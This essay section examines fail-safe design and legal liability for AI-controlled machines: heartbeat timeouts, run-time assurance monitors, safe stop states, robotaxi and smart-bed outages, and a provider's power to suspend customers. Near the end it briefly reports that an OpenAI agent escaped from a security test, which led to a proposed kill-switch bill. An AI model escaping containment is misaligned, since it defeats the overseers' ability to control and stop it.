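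The usual remedy is a *heartbeat*, a short message that the controlling software sends at regular intervals. If several in a row fail to arrive, the machine stops. Google's developer guide also uses "heartbeat" for the message that prompts its model once a second, but that message has no role in stopping the machine.

Someone has to decide how many missed heartbeats should stop the arm. With ten heartbeats a second and a stop after three misses, the arm travels about 30 centimetres before it starts braking. Stopping after two misses would cut that to about 20 centimetres. But if the network loses one message in a hundred at random, two misses in a row will happen about 29 times in an eight-hour shift, and three in a row about once every three or four shifts. Real networks tend to lose messages in bursts, so both figures are probably too low. An operator whose arm stops 29 times a shift will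 soon want somebody to raise the limit or turn it off, and a court may later ask who made that change.

A heartbeat can also continue after the provider's server has frozen, if the integrator's program in the warehouse sends it. Even when the connection is alive, an individual command can be old. Command expiry covers that case, but the arm has to apply it to each action in a chunk, not only when the chunk arrives. Otherwise, the arm could accept a chunk just before the deadline and spend the next second carrying out out-of-date movements.

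### A simple controller that takes over

Stopping the machine is the crudest response to a late or dangerous command. *Run-time assurance* is more flexible. A complex, untrusted controller runs the machine, and a monitor switches to a simple, trusted one when the situation becomes risky. The simple controller does so little that engineers can test it thoroughly or even prove how it behaves.

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes two such systems. Each ran the neural network and the safety software on one chip, in separate compartments. Software called a hypervisor kept the compartments apart, so that a crash or a hack on the network's side couldn't disable the safety side. The monitor could also switch to the simple backup controller if the network's output was late. One system balanced a pendulum upright. Its monitor had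 to switch before the pendulum left the *region of attraction*, the set of positions and speeds from which the backup controller can still recover. The other system was a small rover, for which the researchers set limits on things like speed and distance from obstacles. In both systems, the backup controller prevented failures that the neural network would have caused.

For an arm whose simple controller just brakes, the rule for taking over fits on one line. With speed *v*, reaction time *t*, deceleration *d* and distance *x* to the nearest place it must not enter, the monitor has to act while

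*v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*d*) < *x*

At 1 metre per second, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and the braking assumed above, the left side is 20 centimetres. At 250 millimetres per second, it is about 3 centimetres. The monitor still needs the sensor to locate the person.

A cautious monitor can take over so often that the more capable controller rarely runs. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, address this by giving a mobile robot several trusted controllers and computing the safe region for the current situation while it drives. The robot stayed safe when they injected faults and when a controller trained by imitation was driving. Nesti and colleagues warn that switching back and forth carries its own risk, because two controllers that are each stable can become unstable when the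 system alternates between them.

If the arrangement works, it changes who answers for an update. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) aims to rest the safety argument on the gate that checks commands, so that a company can retrain or replace the model behind it without redoing that argument. Had the warehouse arm had such a gate, the provider's new version could have made it slower or clumsier but should not have made it hit anyone. If the arm had hit someone anyway, the first party to examine would be whoever built the gate.

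The same paper warns that the promise fails under a common way of certifying these gates. This could happen if the integrator measured how often its monitor catches dangerous movements using only movements from the old model. The result may not hold for a new model that moves differently, and the gate has to be safe for any command it might receive.

### When stopping is the dangerous part

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, Baidu's driverless taxi service, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. A traffic officer said at least 100 had stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The police reported no injuries. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos of cars that had run into the stopped taxis, and a passenger whose taxi stopped on an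 elevated ring road.

凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary, attributes the stop to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud, which triggered the cars' "minimal risk" strategy of stopping where they were. Baidu had still not published the cause when the service partly returned in August, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). If the commentary is right, the automatic stop worked as intended but was badly designed, because stopping in lane is reasonable for one car on a quiet street but not for a hundred cars at once, some of them on fast roads.

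A milder version had happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm first, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) admits that a backlog of these requests caused delays that added to the congestion. Staff who easily handle occasional requests can't keep up when cars across a whole city send them at once. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points out that in an earthquake or fire, hundreds of stationary taxis could block the emergency services.

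Carrying on can be just as bad as stopping. Amazon's cloud was disrupted for about fourteen and a half hours on 19 and 20 October 2025, by the times in AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. The disruption disabled Eight Sleep's heated and cooled mattress covers, among other things. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1243* says the beds reportedly relied on a learning algorithm in the cloud and stayed at their last settings. One user complained that half of the bed had set itself to 110°F (43°C) and wouldn't turn down, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Smart bed company reveals new outage mode after AWS crash* (2025).

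The next day, Eight Sleep began sending out an "outage mode" that lets the phone app control the bed over Bluetooth. The speed of the fix suggests that the company could have offered it from the start. In an American lawsuit, a plaintiff generally couldn't use the later fix to prove that the original bed was defective. But if the company denied that a safer design was feasible, the plaintiff could use the fix to show that it was.

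The safe state therefore differs from machine to machine:

| Machine | How a plain stop can injure | A safer state | Who has to specify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm carrying a box | The gripper loses power and drops the box on somebody | Brakes on, and a gripper that holds its load without power | The device maker for the arm, the integrator for the station |
| Self-driving car | It blocks a fast road or an ambulance | Parked off the carriageway, which the car reaches using only its own computer | The company that answers for the vehicle |
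| Drip that keeps up a patient's blood pressure | The drug wears off within minutes | A steady rate that a clinician chose beforehand, with an alarm at the bedside | The device's maker, and the clinician for each patient |

The pump follows the same logic as the insulin systems that fall back on a background dose. The arm's safety distance does not protect against a dropped load, and ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) expressly excludes gravity falls. A box falling from 1.5 metres lands in just over half a second, so the gripper has to keep hold of it. Holding still can also be wrong if the arm has pinned someone against a shelf, so the design should let a colleague release the brakes by hand.

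China is writing the principle into law for cars. According to the same commentary, a draft mandatory standard completed in June 2026 requires a self-driving system to handle a poor connection or failed remote help using its own equipment.

The model provider can't specify any of these states, because it doesn't know what the machine is holding or where it stands. It can tell integrators how its service fails, such as whether it returns an error or stops responding, and whether a dropped connection resumes with old commands. The integrator can then test the machine's response by unplugging the network cable while the arm is holding a box at full height.

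### The provider's power to suspend

A provider's power to stop a machine is mostly a legal power over the customer's account. Under its services agreement of May 2025, OpenAI may limit or suspend a customer's access if the law requires it, if the customer breaks the agreement or OpenAI's policies, or if doing so is necessary to prevent or end a "Security Emergency". It will make reasonable efforts to give notice, but may act without any "to the extent reasonably necessary". A separate clause lets it suspend the service when payment is late, so a robot arm could lose access to its model because the integrator overlooked an invoice.

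The agreement doesn't list danger to people as a separate ground, though a dangerous robot will often break the usage policies. In January 2025 OpenAI cut off an engineer, known online as STS 3D, who had connected its voice interface to a motorised rifle mount. In a video, the engineer said they were under attack from the front left and front right, and the rifle turned and fired at the walls. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Shuts Down Developer Who Made AI-Powered Gun Turret* cites two rules the device broke, a ban on weapons and a ban on automating certain systems that affect personal safety. *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle* reports OpenAI's statement that it had "proactively identified" the violation and contacted the engineer before the press did.

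The case shows that a provider can find and disconnect a dangerous machine. But the rifle and its motors still worked afterward, and Gizmodo notes that many open-source models could replace OpenAI's. The video also made this machine unusually easy to judge. A provider that sees only images and waypoints may be unable to tell a safe picking station from a dangerous one.

Governments may also gain the power to stop a model. After an OpenAI agent escaped from a security test in July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) says the bill would let federal officials order companies to shut down models that endanger human life or the economy. Such an order might well be right for a rogue model, but it would also cut off every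 robot using the model in the same minute, and the officials giving it would have no list of what those robots were carrying.

### Who answers when the service stops

Suppose the provider suspends the integrator's account over a late payment, the arm stops receiving commands, and its gripper drops a box on a worker. In Europe, the worker has a good claim against the integrator because the station became dangerous when its connection failed. If the device maker designed the gripper, the worker has a good claim against the device maker for the same reason.

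The claim against the provider is weaker. Every online service fails sometimes, so a model that stops answering isn't obviously defective. The claim is stronger if the provider sold the model for continuous motor control and knew that customers' machines had no fallback. In the United States, the worker could also argue that the provider was careless to cut off a machine it knew was moving when it could easily have given a warning.

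Between the companies, the integrator is likely to bear most of the cost. The suspension was within the provider's rights, so the integrator can't easily call it a breach. An indemnity like the one in OpenAI's terms would pass the provider's share to the integrator too. If the robot model is a beta product, OpenAI's terms exclude all of OpenAI's liability to the customer and allow changes at any time without notice.

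If an outage happens because computers the provider rents from a cloud company fail, the provider may have a claim against that company under their contract, but the injured worker may have none under the Directive. Baidu's case would be simpler because Baidu both runs the taxi service and supplies the driving software. A driver who hit a stationary taxi would not have to work out which of several companies to blame.

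Retiring a model is different because the provider normally announces the date in advance. An integrator that ignored the date and let its arm stop with a box in the air has little excuse. Replacing the model in a hurry is probably more dangerous. After a shutdown as quick as that of Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, an integrator that needed three months of testing had to choose between leaving its robots idle and running a model it hadn't finished testing. If it ran the model and someone was hurt, it would be responsible for that choice. It could fairly ask the provider to share the cost if the notice was too short for anyone to test properly, but it would need a contract that supported the claim.

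### When the provider knew and did nothing

Suppose other warehouses had already told the provider that its new version sent robot arms towards people, and the provider left it running. In Europe, the provider is liable to the worker for a defective model whether or not it knew of the defect, but the reports would be strong evidence that the defect existed. They could also increase the provider's share when the companies divide the compensation between them. If a court found the provider's inaction grossly negligent, the liability cap in OpenAI's agreement would no longer protect it.

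American law starts by favouring the provider. Under the *Restatement* on product liability, a seller may have to warn customers about a danger it discovers after the sale, but it normally has no duty to recall the product unless a regulator orders it to or it has volunteered. This rule makes much more sense when a recall means collecting a million products than it does for a hosted model, because the provider could often return all its customers to the old version within the hour. A court could reasonably treat each new command from the model as the provider's own act, rather than as a failure to recall a product sold long ago.

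The danger may instead come from what one customer has built, as it did with the rifle. Courts hold people liable for lending a car to someone they know drives recklessly, and a plaintiff could argue that a provider did much the same if it kept serving the rifle's builder after seeing the video. That rule developed for physical objects, so it is uncertain whether a court would extend it to an online service.

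A strict duty to suspend would reward providers for not looking for faults, the same problem that Ramakrishnan raised about testing. It might also lead a nervous provider to cut off hundreds of machines over one unconfirmed report, and some of those machines will be badly designed for a sudden stop. These are good objections to a rule that demands suspension, but they don't excuse a provider that has the reports and does nothing. The provider can warn integrators and operators the same day, restore the old version where they have tested it, and tell the machines to finish with whatever they are holding before it stops sending commands. It would need to cut a machine off without warning only when letting it run for another minute is more dangerous than stopping it, as with a rifle that fires on request.
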